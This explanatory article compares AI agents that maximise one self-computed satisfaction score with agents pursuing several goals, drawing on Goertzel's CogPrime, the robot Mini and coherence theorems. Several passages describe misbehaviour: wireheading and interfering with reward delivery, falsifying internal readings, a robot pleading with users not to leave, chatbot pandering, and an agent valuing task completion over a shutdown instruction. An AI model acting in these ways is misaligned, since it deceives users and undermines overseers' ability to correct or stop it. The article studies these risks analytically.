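# Artificial agents with one top-level goal: the risks of maximising a self-measured satisfaction score, compared with pursuing several goals

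## Goals, measures and the choices a designer makes

An artificial agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Some designers give the agent one top-level goal, which is to raise a score it computes about itself, usually called something like "satisfaction" or "wellbeing". Others give it several top-level goals, such as keeping a person safe, learning new things and staying in working order. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls top-level goals "ubergoals" in his designs for general-purpose AI. A single score makes any two options comparable and gives the designer a measure of progress. People worry about this approach because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once something optimises it (Goodhart's law), and because an agent that computes its own score may find ways to raise it without improving anything else.

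### Agents, goals and rewards

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, divides an agent's cycle into four parts: the state of the environment, the agent's internal state, the action and the observation. The agent picks an action, the action changes the environment, the agent receives an observation, and the observation changes its internal state. If an old woman is cold, that fact is part of the state of the environment. A thermometer reading is an observation. A record in a robot's memory that she is cold is part of the robot's internal state, and the record may be wrong.

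Designers can specify what they want from an agent as a goal or as a reward. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, treat a goal as a partial description of the end states somebody desires, and a reward as a number that goes with reaching a state or performing an action. The goal "lunch is on the table", for example, leaves the route open, and in the simplest kind of planning the agent takes the shortest one. A reward function assigns numbers along the way, and the agent seeks the largest total, normally with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

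A designer can turn a goal into a reward by giving the agent a fixed amount when it stops in a state that satisfies the goal, and nothing otherwise. Discounting later rewards then encourages the agent to finish sooner. Either form can leave out something the designer wants. If the goal is to have lunch on the table, for example, yesterday's lunch, if still there, would satisfy it. Rani and colleagues expected people without AI training to do better with goals than with rewards. Their participants strongly preferred goals but did about equally well with both.

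A utility function is more general than a reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) adopts a version that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent calculates the discounted total utility it can expect after each available action, and takes the action with the highest total. A reward-seeking agent is a special case in which each observation includes a number r and the utility of a history is the latest r, so the agent's goal is, by definition, about a number it receives.

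A top-level goal is one that the agent does not derive from any other goal. A subgoal is one that the agent adopts because it estimates that reaching it will serve a higher goal. These are also called terminal and instrumental goals, or ends and means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with an AI assistant that observes a woman named Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The right way to help her depends on the reason, which her choice does not reveal. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should help her get them more often, but if she would rather have ice cream, it should help her get a healthier ice cream.

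All of this applies best to agents whose designers write down the goal themselves, and less well to today's large language models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced systems have. Research on aligning those systems with human intentions therefore mostly concerns their behaviour.

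### A household robot

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly woman in her home. It has three readings, each between 0 and 1. Its comfort reading, C, comes from a wristband that takes her pulse and skin temperature and from a camera that watches her face. B is the charge in its battery. L rises with the number of new things it has learned that day, up to a cap. The robot combines them into a satisfaction score:

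S = 0.6C + 0.2B + 0.2L

A formula like this, which turns several levels into one ranking of options, is called an aggregation rule. The weights here are arbitrary, as they often are in practice. Suppose comfort is at 0.7, charge at 0.4 and learning at 0.2, for a score of 0.54. The robot predicts that an hour on its charger would fill the battery but lower comfort to 0.6, for a score of 0.60. It predicts that reading the newspaper aloud would raise comfort to 0.9 and learning to 0.3 but lower charge to 0.3, for a score of 0.66, so it reads the newspaper.

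The designers care about battery charge only because a robot with a flat battery is useless, yet the formula counts charge as if it were good in itself. Marklund and colleagues call it conflation when a reward function mixes a state's own worth with the rewards it makes possible later. Designers often do this deliberately, because an agent learns faster if it gets rewards for intermediate steps.

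Real robots come close to this example. Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues (2018), in *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots*, describe Mini, a tabletop robot that plays educational games with people. Mini has two artificial needs. Its need for interaction grows by 1 point every five seconds, up to 90, and drops to zero after a game with the user. Its need for rest grows by 0.8 points every five seconds, up to 100, and shrinks three times as fast while the robot sleeps. Mini computes its own wellbeing as an ideal value minus the sum of the two needs:

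wellbeing = ideal wellbeing − (need for interaction + need for rest)

Mini's reward is the change in this number from one step to the next. If the need for interaction is 60 and the robot gets somebody to play, it earns 60 points, minus any increase in the need for rest during the game. It learns by trial and error to estimate how good each action is in each situation. One action is to attract attention with phrases that include a request not to leave. That action lowers neither need by itself, and leads to a reward only if a game follows. The formula has no term for whether the person enjoyed the game.

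### From the reading to the resident

The designers of the household robot want the resident to live well. That is the intended objective, whether or not anything measures it. The comfort reading is a proxy, a measure used in place of the objective because it is easier to compute.

The measure can differ from the goal in two ways, and a better sensor fixes only one. The reading can be wrong about comfort, because the wristband slips or the resident smiles out of politeness. Comfort is also only part of living well. *Designing for flourishing* (2025), a paper on social robots for older adults, starts from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. In this theory, wellbeing depends on three needs: to act from one's own values, to meet challenges that match one's abilities, and to feel close to other people. Nursing home residents appear to put closeness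 first, though individuals differ a good deal. A robot that carried the resident everywhere and answered her letters could keep an accurate comfort reading near 1 while leaving her with little to do and nobody to see.

Engineers distinguish these as specification and validation. Specification defines how a system should behave, and validation checks that the definition meets the needs of the people the system affects. The Singapore AI Safety Institute gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions when its developers train it to produce answers users approve of. The developers specified approval as a stand-in for sound advice, but did not specify sound advice itself.

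### Four separate choices

The question of whether an agent should have one goal or several is often mixed with other questions. The household robot described so far has one top-level goal. That goal is about a reading, the robot takes the reading itself, and it maximises, meaning that it always prefers a higher score to a lower one. Each of these four features can change without changing the other three.

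| Version of the robot | Top-level goals | What they refer to | Who measures | What the robot does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One | Reading | Robot | Maximises |
| Several goals | Three | Reading | Robot | Maximises |
| Goal about the world | One | World | Robot | Maximises |
| Outside measurer | One | Reading | Visiting nurse | Maximises |
| Target range | One | Reading | Robot | Keeps it between 0.7 and 0.9 |

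**Number of goals.** To give the robot three top-level goals, the designers delete the satisfaction score and tell it to raise comfort, charge and learning, each for its own sake. They must also give it a rule for conflicts between these goals. One simple rule is to attend to whichever reading is lowest. With comfort at 0.7, charge at 0.4 and learning at 0.2, the robot now explores the cupboards, whereas the original robot read the newspaper. Mini uses a similar rule to choose which need to act on. It picks the most intense one, after adding a small bonus for circumstances such as a user's presence. But it learns from the single wellbeing number, so a designer can use both arrangements in one machine. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that one number is always enough, because every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling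 the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out what must be true of a set of goals for the hypothesis to hold.

**World or reading.** "The resident is comfortable" and "my comfort gauge is high" recommend the same actions for as long as the gauge works. Suppose the wristband jams and the comfort reading sticks at 1. For the original robot the comfort term is now full, nothing it does for the resident can add to the score, and it turns to its battery and its learning. A robot with a goal about the world treats the gauge as evidence. It hears her coughing and calling out, and puts the chance that she is comfortable at 0.3. If her being comfortable is worth 1 and her being uncomfortable 0, the present situation is worth

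0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and going to see her has a lot to offer. This is the approach of Hibbard, who has the agent first infer a model of its environment from what it has done and observed, and then compute utility from the model. He compares it with his own concern for his dogs. They are out of his sight, he takes them to be resting in the kitchen, and what he cares about is how they are, not what he can see of them. The robot still computes a number inside its own processor, but the number is an estimate of something outside. The price is that the designers must describe "the resident" and "comfortable" before they know what the robot's learned model will look like, and the description may match nothing in it.

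An agent's score can come from the agent itself, an outside person or an instrument. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot that must dock with its charger when its battery runs low. It earns 100 points for connecting and 0 for anything else, and the rule that awards the points may be built into the robot or known only to an outside teacher. Similarly, a visiting nurse could take over the household robot's scoring and send it a figure every evening. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Sutton and his colleague David Silver propose that agents learn from signals such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results, and not from human ratings alone.

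If a nurse takes the measurement instead, the robot's goal is still a high figure rather than anything about the resident. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines an idealised agent that receives a large reward whenever the world is as its designers want it. The agent cannot determine from any observation whether its goal is that state of the world or the arrival of the reward. If it treats the reward as the goal, it has a reason to interfere with how the reward is delivered. Researchers call this interference wireheading.

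Who does the measuring may also matter to users because they may feel less safe with a robot whose decisions they cannot influence. In *A biologically inspired decision-making system*, Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues (2023) tested a later version of Mini, a robot meant for older people with cognitive impairment. Nineteen participants gave it more than 4 out of 5 for intelligence and likability but only 3.15 for how safe it felt. The researchers thought this was probably because participants could not influence its decisions, but the study did not test that explanation.

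**Maximising or regulating.** An agent regulates a quantity when it keeps it within a target range. The usual example is a thermostat, which compares room temperature with a set point and switches on the air conditioning when the two differ. A household robot that regulates its satisfaction score between 0.7 and 0.9 behaves much like the original while the score is 0.54. At 0.75, the original robot keeps looking for ways to reach 0.76, while the regulating robot has no reason to act until the score is about to leave the range.

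Published designs do not always distinguish between keeping a variable within an acceptable range and maximising it. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2021), a review, uses the thermostat to explain a family of robots, then gives their goal as keeping wellbeing as high as possible. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues describe the robot Mini both as keeping its needs within an acceptable range and as maximising its wellbeing. These descriptions agree when both needs are zero, because Mini's wellbeing is then at its maximum, but they differ below that maximum. Mini's need for interaction cannot control its behaviour until it reaches 20 points, so a need of 15 counts as acceptable. But the reward Mini learns from counts every point of reduction, so bringing a need of 15 down to zero still earns a reward of 15.

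## Ubergoals in Goertzel's Novamente and CogPrime designs

CogPrime, a design for a general-purpose AI, gives an agent several top-level goals and a target range for each. Goertzel (2012) outlined the design in *CogPrime*, and *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) sets out its goal system in detail. CogPrime's account of motivation comes from Psi, a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner that the AI researcher Joscha Bach later refined. OpenCog, an open-source software framework, implements part of CogPrime, and a version of OpenCog controlled virtual dogs in 2007 and 2008. By Goertzel's account, the developers had tested CogPrime's way of handling goals only in fairly simple virtual-world cases, so most claims about how it behaves are predictions from the design.

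### From demands to ubergoals

CogPrime stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Each node or link has a truth value, which gives an estimated probability and how much evidence supports it. Each also has a short-term importance value, which governs how much processor time it gets now, and a long-term importance value, which governs whether it stays in memory.

A demand is a node whose truth value comes from code that runs repeatedly and computes, for example, how much novelty the agent is perceiving. Other demands include alertness, reward from teachers and social contact. Designers imitating a dog could add hunger and thirst.

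Each demand has a corresponding top-level goal, called an urge in Psi. Goertzel and colleagues preferred "ubergoal" because it better conveys that the goal is at the top of the system. For example, the demand for novelty is a measure of how much novelty there is, and its ubergoal is to keep that measure satisfactory. Their examples of ubergoals are to stay alert and alive, to experience and learn new things, to get reward from the teachers, and to enjoy rich social interactions. Programmers supply the list, and an immature system cannot change it.

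The short-term importance of an ubergoal represents its urgency. While a demand is within its target range, its ubergoal has an urgency of zero and the agent puts no effort into it. For example, an agent does not look for more novelty when its surroundings provide enough, but if they become monotonous, the urgency rises and the agent starts looking for something new. The ubergoal's long-term importance can stay at its maximum throughout, so that the system never deletes it. A household robot designed this way would regulate comfort, charge and learning separately, and would have no overall score to raise.

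Goertzel has also proposed a rather different set of goals. In an article for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he listed eight weighted goals for an advanced OpenCog system:

- joy
- growth
- choice
- continuity
- novelty
- human pleasure and fulfilment
- human pleasure with the system itself
- self-preservation

He defined the first three as quantities to maximise across the universe. Joy, for instance, is the total pleasure that sentient beings appear to experience. Goals like these have no target range in which their urgency falls to zero, and they concern the world more than the agent's own condition. He thought a formula might work for novelty, but he would state most of the others in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. He wanted such goals to give the system a general direction rather than control it as closely as a temperature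 range controls a thermostat.

### From an ubergoal to an action

CogPrime uses an artificial currency to allocate computing resources. The system pays currency to the ubergoals, and designers can give an ubergoal more weight by paying it more. The system then moves currency from each ubergoal to subgoals that seem likely to help achieve it, and from those to further subgoals. Currency from an ubergoal of maintaining energy might fund a search for an electrical outlet, and some of it might then fund an attempt to remember where the agent last saw one. Running a procedure costs currency, so the system can run more expensive procedures for well-funded goals.

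The system first attaches a promise of currency to the subgoal, which Goertzel and colleagues call a request for service. It converts the promise into currency when the subgoal needs it, and can withdraw the promise before then. Promises can add up to more than the system has. If a goal has 10 units and either of two subgoals would achieve it, the system can promise 10 units to each, give the currency to whichever needs it first and cancel the other promise. If the goal needs both subgoals, the promises have a joint limit. For example, a robot playing fetch has to get the ball and then deliver it, so if the game has 10 units, the two steps together can use no more than 10.

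CogPrime derives new subgoals by inference. Its reasoning component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, looks for statements whose truth would make an existing goal more likely to be satisfied. In one of the book's examples, an agent with an ubergoal of external novelty learns that its demand for novelty is satisfied to a significant degree when a person named Bob gives it a picture to look at. The case for making this a subgoal depends on how much a picture raises the chance of satisfying the goal. Suppose novelty reaches its target range on 80% of occasions when Bob gives the agent a picture and on 30% of other occasions. The difference of 50 percentage points is a good reason to make "Bob gives me a picture" a subgoal.

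The agent also needs something to do about it. CogPrime stores rules which state that, in a certain context, a certain procedure tends to achieve a certain goal. One such rule is that when Bob is nearby, asking him to show a picture tends to bring novelty. The whole process then runs as follows:

1. The surroundings become monotonous, and the novelty code computes a level below the target range.
2. The novelty ubergoal becomes more urgent and receives more currency.
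3. The system promises some of this currency to the subgoal "Bob gives me a picture".
4. Bob is nearby, so the system considers asking him. It weighs the effort against the chance of success and runs the procedure.
5. Bob shows the agent a picture, novelty returns to its target range, and the ubergoal's urgency falls to zero.

A goal counts as a subgoal if achieving it predicts that a higher goal will be satisfied, and an ubergoal's satisfaction is a number computed by the agent's own code. Goertzel and colleagues suggest "making teachers smile" as a possible subgoal of getting reward from teachers. It would count whether the teachers smiled because the robot had learned something or because it had fallen over, as long as they gave a reward in both cases.

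### Averages over goals and over time

CogPrime also has an overall measure, which Goertzel and colleagues call Pleasure. A piece of code compares how well the ubergoals are satisfied with how well the system expected them to be. Suppose four ubergoals stand at 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.7, and that Pleasure is the actual average minus the expected one. Pleasure is then 0.2 if the system expected 0.5, and −0.1 if it expected 0.8. If the average had been 0.7 for a month, the system would presumably expect 0.7, and the same conditions would then give it a Pleasure of 0.

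The designers leave the kind of average open. They suggest a power average, which in its usual form is

average = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the satisfaction levels of the n ubergoals, and p is a number the designer chooses. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average, which is 0.7 in the example. With p = 2, it is about 0.73, because high values count for more. Goertzel and colleagues expect that different choices could produce systems with different "personalities".

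Pleasure is not one of the ubergoals. Currency starts from the separate ubergoals, so an agent with high Pleasure may still be working on the one demand that has left its target range.

An ubergoal's truth value is typically the average satisfaction of a demand over some period, and the length of that period can change what the agent does. Suppose novelty has been at 0.2 for six days and reaches 0.9 on the seventh. The average for the last day is 0.9, but the average for the week is (6 × 0.2 + 0.9) / 7 = 0.3. If the target range starts at 0.5, the agent has enough novelty by the daily average but too little by the weekly one.

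The designers therefore suggest that one demand can have several ubergoals, such as CurrentNovelty and LongTermNovelty, or CurrentHealth and LongTermHealth. They illustrate the problem with an agent that wants to please Bob, who likes surprising structures and ideas. The agent can either build things to show him now or spend the time studying. Bob already knows the basics, so studying will not help the agent surprise him for some time, but it may let the agent surprise him much more later. They describe this as a form of the familiar choice between exploring and exploiting what one already knows, and offer no easy solution. Separate short-term and long-term ubergoals at least help the agent consider both.

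A designer could also combine the different periods for one demand into a single ubergoal. Goertzel and colleagues do not think this choice matters much, and prefer separate ubergoals only because they make things slightly simpler for the rest of the system.

### Failures the designers foresaw

The goals an agent acts on can drift from the list its programmers gave it. Goertzel and colleagues describe three ways this could happen while the list stays the same.

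**Dropping a hard ubergoal.** If some ubergoals are easier to achieve than others, the system may choose to ignore the hard ones, because it selects goals by combining the currency promised to each with an estimate of its feasibility. Suppose a robot in a laboratory is short of both novelty and company. People are always willing to chat, but the robot has already examined everything in the room, so it could choose company every time.

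Goertzel imagines a teacher who asks a robot to use blocks to build something the teacher has not seen before. The ubergoal of pleasing the teacher gets a lot of currency because there are fairly clear ways to achieve it. The ubergoal of gaining knowledge gets less because it is not immediately relevant. If the teacher kept making requests, the robot might neglect knowledge for a long time. Rising urgency should eventually correct this, but urgency makes a goal more important without making it easier to achieve. The outcome depends on how the system weighs importance against feasibility. The book proposes setting the parameters appropriately but gives no values.

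A subgoal that serves several ubergoals can collect currency from all of them. Being near Bob, for example, might serve novelty, company and reward by bringing the agent pictures, conversation and praise. If each of these ubergoals has 10 units of currency and passes on 6, being near Bob has 18 units, more than any ubergoal. It then acts like an ubergoal, though no programmer put it on the list. This need not do any harm as long as being near Bob really does help with all three.

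The system may forget why it adopted a subgoal and keep pursuing it after the reason no longer applies. Suppose Bob runs out of new pictures and starts showing the old ones again. If the agent still links Bob's pictures with novelty but has lost the evidence for that link, it may keep asking for pictures that bring it nothing new. The subgoal could take more currency than any ubergoal without helping to achieve one. Goertzel and colleagues call this "obviously very bad". They think designers can prevent it by having the system put a lot of attention into checking and updating its reasons for each subgoal. This checking uses the same limited computing resources that the agent needs to pursue its goals.

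In the IEET article, Goertzel describes another problem that can arise even with a single goal. A precise formula for novelty may take too long to compute, so the system develops rough approximations for different situations and works to satisfy those instead. Bad approximations could lead it to believe it is experiencing novelty when, by the original formula, it is not. They could also lead it to conclude that improving its approximations would bring no further novelty, and so have no reason to correct the mistake. Programmers could make the system spend a fixed amount of effort on better estimates, but Goertzel notes that its existing subgoals would still influence how it used that effort.

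These predictions come from reasoning about the design, and nobody had a CogPrime system advanced enough to test them properly. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the science of how a set of ubergoals changes "basically does not exist at the moment". They wanted mathematical models before anyone let a capable system edit its own ubergoals.

### A version with a single ubergoal

Neither Goertzel's overview of CogPrime nor the book's chapters on goals describe a system whose only ubergoal is its own satisfaction score. The book comes closest in a few examples of stored knowledge where the result of an action, such as giving the ball to the teacher during a game of fetch, is a node named "Satisfaction". The suggestion to merge ubergoals covers only those for the same demand over different time periods. But a designer could build a single-ubergoal version from parts that CogPrime already has.

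The code for each demand would stay as it is. A further piece of code would average the demands into a satisfaction score, and the only ubergoal would be to make that score high. The currency and the inference would work as before. The main changes are these:

| Part of the design | Several ubergoals | One satisfaction ubergoal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of currency | Every ubergoal | The satisfaction ubergoal alone |
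| Relative importance of the demands | Depends on each ubergoal's payment and urgency | Depends on the averaging formula |
| A demand within its target range | Attracts no effort | Attracts effort if raising it raises the score |
| A demand below its target range | Makes its ubergoal urgent | Matters only through its effect on the score |
| Status of novelty, health and company | Top-level goals that stay in memory | Subgoals that the system can stop funding or forget |
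| Short and long time periods | Can have separate ubergoals | Must all go into one formula |

Suppose health and company are at 0.9, novelty is at 0.3, and each has a target range starting at 0.5. In the original design, novelty is the only urgent ubergoal, so the agent looks for something new. In the single-ubergoal version, the score is the average, 0.7. If the designers gave the score a target range starting at 0.6, the agent would have no reason to do anything, because good health and company would make up for the lack of novelty.

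The designers could drop the range and have the agent maximise the score, as the household robot did. The agent would then keep working, but not necessarily on novelty. With an ordinary average, raising company from 0.9 to 1 adds as much to the score as raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.4, so the agent will work on company if that is easier to improve. A different average could favour the least satisfied demand, but the designers would have to build that preference into the formula. In the original design, the separate target ranges produce it.

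This also changes what counts as a failure. If an agent with several ubergoals gives up on novelty, it fails to meet one of its top-level goals, and its programmers can see that something has gone wrong. But an agent with only a satisfaction score may be doing exactly what its goal requires if it gives up on novelty because company raises the score with less effort. The problem of forgotten reasons remains, and now also applies to novelty, health and company, because the agent pursues each of them only because it believes they raise the score.

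Pleasure, which CogPrime already computes, would be a worse score to maximise because it depends on expectations. An agent that scored 0.7 and expected 0.7 could raise its Pleasure from 0 to 0.3 by lowering its expectation to 0.4, without meeting any demand better. CogPrime's reasoning is supposed to keep its estimates accurate, which would work against this. But if the agent's expectations were accurate on average, good and bad surprises would cancel out, and its long-run average Pleasure would be close to zero however well or badly its demands were met. Maximising Pleasure would then give the agent little lasting reason to meet them.

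In both versions, the goals still depend on the agent's own readings. An agent with several ubergoals could satisfy one by changing the input to that goal's code, but this would not by itself satisfy the others. With a single score, a large enough false reading for one demand could make up for real shortages in the rest.

### One dominant goal in Novamente

Goertzel had considered a different way to put one goal in charge while working on Novamente, an earlier AI design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had proposed that an AI should have a hierarchy of goals with "Friendliness" at the top, and should pursue any other goal only as far as it believed that goal served Friendliness. Goertzel (2002) replied in *Novamente goal system*, a draft book section that he posted to a mailing list, that Novamente had no built-in hierarchy but that its programmers could produce nearly the same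 effect with suitable settings.

They would need to supply constant activation to a goal node named MaximizeFriendliness, so that the system always pursued it avidly, and encourage the system to form links that made other goals into subgoals of Friendliness. Over time, the system would build an approximation of Yudkowsky's hierarchy for itself.

The other goals remain in the network, and Friendliness dominates them only to the extent that it gets more activation and the system forms the right links. A goal not yet linked to Friendliness could still influence what the system does. In the single-ubergoal version of CogPrime, the satisfaction score is the only original source of currency, so other goals can get currency only by appearing to serve the score.

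The constant activation also differs from CogPrime's treatment of urgency. A CogPrime ubergoal stops attracting effort when its demand is in range, so the system can work on the other ubergoals. MaximizeFriendliness would keep receiving activation however friendly the system had already been, and its name implies that no level of friendliness is enough. The other goals would get attention mainly when the system predicted that they would help with Friendliness.

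However, Friendliness is a very different goal from a high satisfaction score, because it is meant to concern how the system treats people rather than how well the system's own demands are met. Goertzel's doubts were about whether Friendliness would keep its meaning as the system modified itself, since the meaning of any node in Novamente depends on its links to a huge number of others.

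## Whether several goals always amount to one

A household robot with separate top-level goals for comfort, charge and learning appears to have three goals. A common argument in AI safety concludes that if the robot is coherent, it has in effect only one. Suppose it treats a point of comfort as worth three points of charge. Its choices between the two then match those of a robot whose only goal is to maximise 3C + B. The general argument has three steps:

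1. An agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency can end up with less than it could have had, by its own ranking. A coherent agent therefore follows the rules.
2. If an agent's preferences follow the rules, some function gives every outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the option with the highest expected number.
3. An agent that always prefers the option with the highest expected number has, in effect, the single goal of making that number high.

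The middle step is a theorem, but critics dispute whether a coherent agent has to follow the rules. The conclusion also depends on what "in effect" means.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s as part of their work on game theory. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the robot can arrange a concert, a card game or a quiet evening for the resident, and ranks them in that order. The theorem's rules, or axioms, are these:

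- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the robot prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it ranks the concert at least as high as the game, and the game at least as high as the quiet evening, it ranks the concert at least as high as the quiet evening.
- Independence: if it prefers the concert to the game, it also prefers a coin toss between the concert and a quiet evening to a coin toss between the game and a quiet evening. The same holds for a coin with any bias.
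- Continuity: at some probability, the robot is indifferent between the game for certain and a gamble that brings either the concert or the quiet evening.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. Continuity also provides a way to find the numbers. Give the concert 1 and the quiet evening 0. If the robot is indifferent between the game and a 70% chance of the concert, the game's utility is

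0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The robot should then prefer the game to a 60% chance of the concert, and the concert at 80% to the game.

The numbers 30, 24 and 10 would do just as well as 1, 0.7 and 0, because they rank every lottery the same way. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare utilities and rewards to the wording of a sentence, and the agent's ranking of options to the sentence's meaning. Two utility functions with the same ranking have the same meaning, much as "the dog chased the cat" describes the same event as "the cat fled from the dog, which was chasing it". A utility of 0.7 therefore need not be the level of anything inside the robot.

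The independence and continuity axioms are needed only when outcomes are uncertain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function over a countable set of outcomes that happen for certain. The book adds that an artificial agent that broke completeness might have no way to decide between two actions. An agent that broke independence or continuity could still decide, but its decisions might change in unintuitive ways as its probability estimates changed.

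### Options that an agent cannot rank

In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley describes a traveller who finds it impossible to compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. A traveller who found the two equally good would prefer the safari if it came with £50 of spending money, but one who cannot compare them may still have no preference.

One traditional defence of completeness is that people do choose in the end. But a traveller can choose between two holidays by tossing a coin, without ranking one above the other. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several theorists who rejected completeness as a requirement of rationality, including Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage.

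Treating such choices as rankings can mislead a system that learns from them. Developers of large language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between answers she cannot compare will look irrational to an assistant learning her preferences, because she may pick differently on different occasions. In earlier work that they build on, an assistant had less reason to defer to a person when it was too sure of what she wanted and considered her irrational.

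The main argument for completeness is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defines this as an argument that agents who violate some requirement could end up paying for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew beforehand which choices they would face. Suppose the traveller starts with the safari and the £50. Somebody offers her the scuba holiday in exchange for both, and she accepts, since she does not prefer what she has. The same person then offers her the safari without the £50 in exchange for the scuba holiday, and she accepts again. She has lost £50, though neither exchange went against her preferences. Gustafsson uses an argument of this type to support completeness, then relies on completeness in arguing for the other three axioms.

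Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that the traveller can protect herself with a simple policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the safari with £50, so she refuses the safari without it and keeps the scuba holiday, which she does not consider worse than what she started with. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, works out a formal rule for such choices and the conditions under which an agent that follows it avoids foreseeable losses.

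Thornley's broader objection is to the first step of the argument for a single goal. AI safety researchers had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy when a better one is available. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the theorems they cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and finds that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates them.

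Critics of the policy object that it gradually completes the traveller's preferences. Once she has given up the safari that came with £50, she acts as if she preferred scuba to the plain safari. But another traveller with the same tastes who started with the scuba holiday could still accept the plain safari. No single ranking of the holidays predicts what both travellers do. A utility function could describe both travellers' choices only by assigning numbers to whole histories of offers and refusals.

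Incomplete preferences cause a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether trading one orange for three apples would be better or worse than keeping what it has, and the same is true of trading one apple for three oranges. A coin toss between these trades brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, so an agent that judges by averages should prefer the toss to keeping what it has. Yet it does not prefer either possible result to keeping what it has. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general, because with enough options that an agent cannot rank, independence is incompatible with the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if some outcome of the preferred lottery is better than some outcome of the other.

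*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* finds a similar conflict with transitivity. It starts from the principle that if one option never does worse than another, an agent should not prefer the second. Any plausible theory for incomplete preferences that satisfies this principle violates transitivity, which exposes the agent to a more serious money pump than the traveller's.

Money pumps are therefore not enough to show that a coherent agent must have complete preferences, but an agent with incomplete preferences has to give up something else that looks reasonable. Maximising expected utility has drawbacks too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality does not require coherence in this sense, and cites an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that maximising expected utility can take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits. For example, a household robot could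 spend so long calculating an exact rate of exchange between comfort and learning that it had no time left to help with either.

### Goals with strict priority

Continuity fails when one goal has strict priority over another, so that no gain in the lower goal can make up for any loss in the higher one. This is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

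If the robot knew exactly what each action would bring, a single number could represent this. Suppose comfort has strict priority over learning, and the robot measures both in whole points from 0 to 100. The function

u = 101 × comfort + learning

gives the right ranking, because one extra point of comfort adds 101 and learning can never add more than 100. It stops working when there is uncertainty. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point of comfort lowers expected utility by 0.101, so the robot would take that chance for a single point of learning. A larger weight on comfort only reduces the risk that the robot will accept. No finite weight reduces it to zero. And if comfort and learning can take any value on a continuous scale, no function with ordinary numbers as its values gives the right ranking even when outcomes are certain.

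*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. A house fire might be an example. Continuity requires some probability at which the robot would be indifferent between a dull evening and a gamble on a concert or a fire, but in this case there is none. Melvin Hausner had proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but the utility may be an ordered list of numbers. With a single unsafe outcome, Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough: the probability of staying safe, and the expected utility if the outcome is safe. The agent compares options on the second number only when they tie on the first.

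They illustrate this with an agent that has four moves. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward because the route there is more dangerous. From another, the routes are equally safe, so it goes for the reward. They also prove that such an agent, like one with a single reward, always has a best policy that does not depend on where it starts and requires no random choices. An agent that instead maximises one reward while keeping another above a set level can lack such a policy.

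Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down strict priority, so that no task can be valuable enough to outweigh it. If obeying the instruction is worth 100 and finishing a task is worth 150, an agent that adds the values together will finish the task instead of shutting down.

Under strict priority, a lower goal matters only when options tie on the higher one, and exact ties are rare. If making tea and reading aloud differ in fire risk by one part in a billion, a robot that puts safety first must choose the safer one, whatever the resident wants. Some algorithms therefore accept a small loss on the higher goal to serve the lower one, which brings back a limited trade-off. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

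An agent with strict priorities has one consistent ranking of its options. Its goals combine in that sense, but a single satisfaction score cannot represent the ranking.

### Combining the readings

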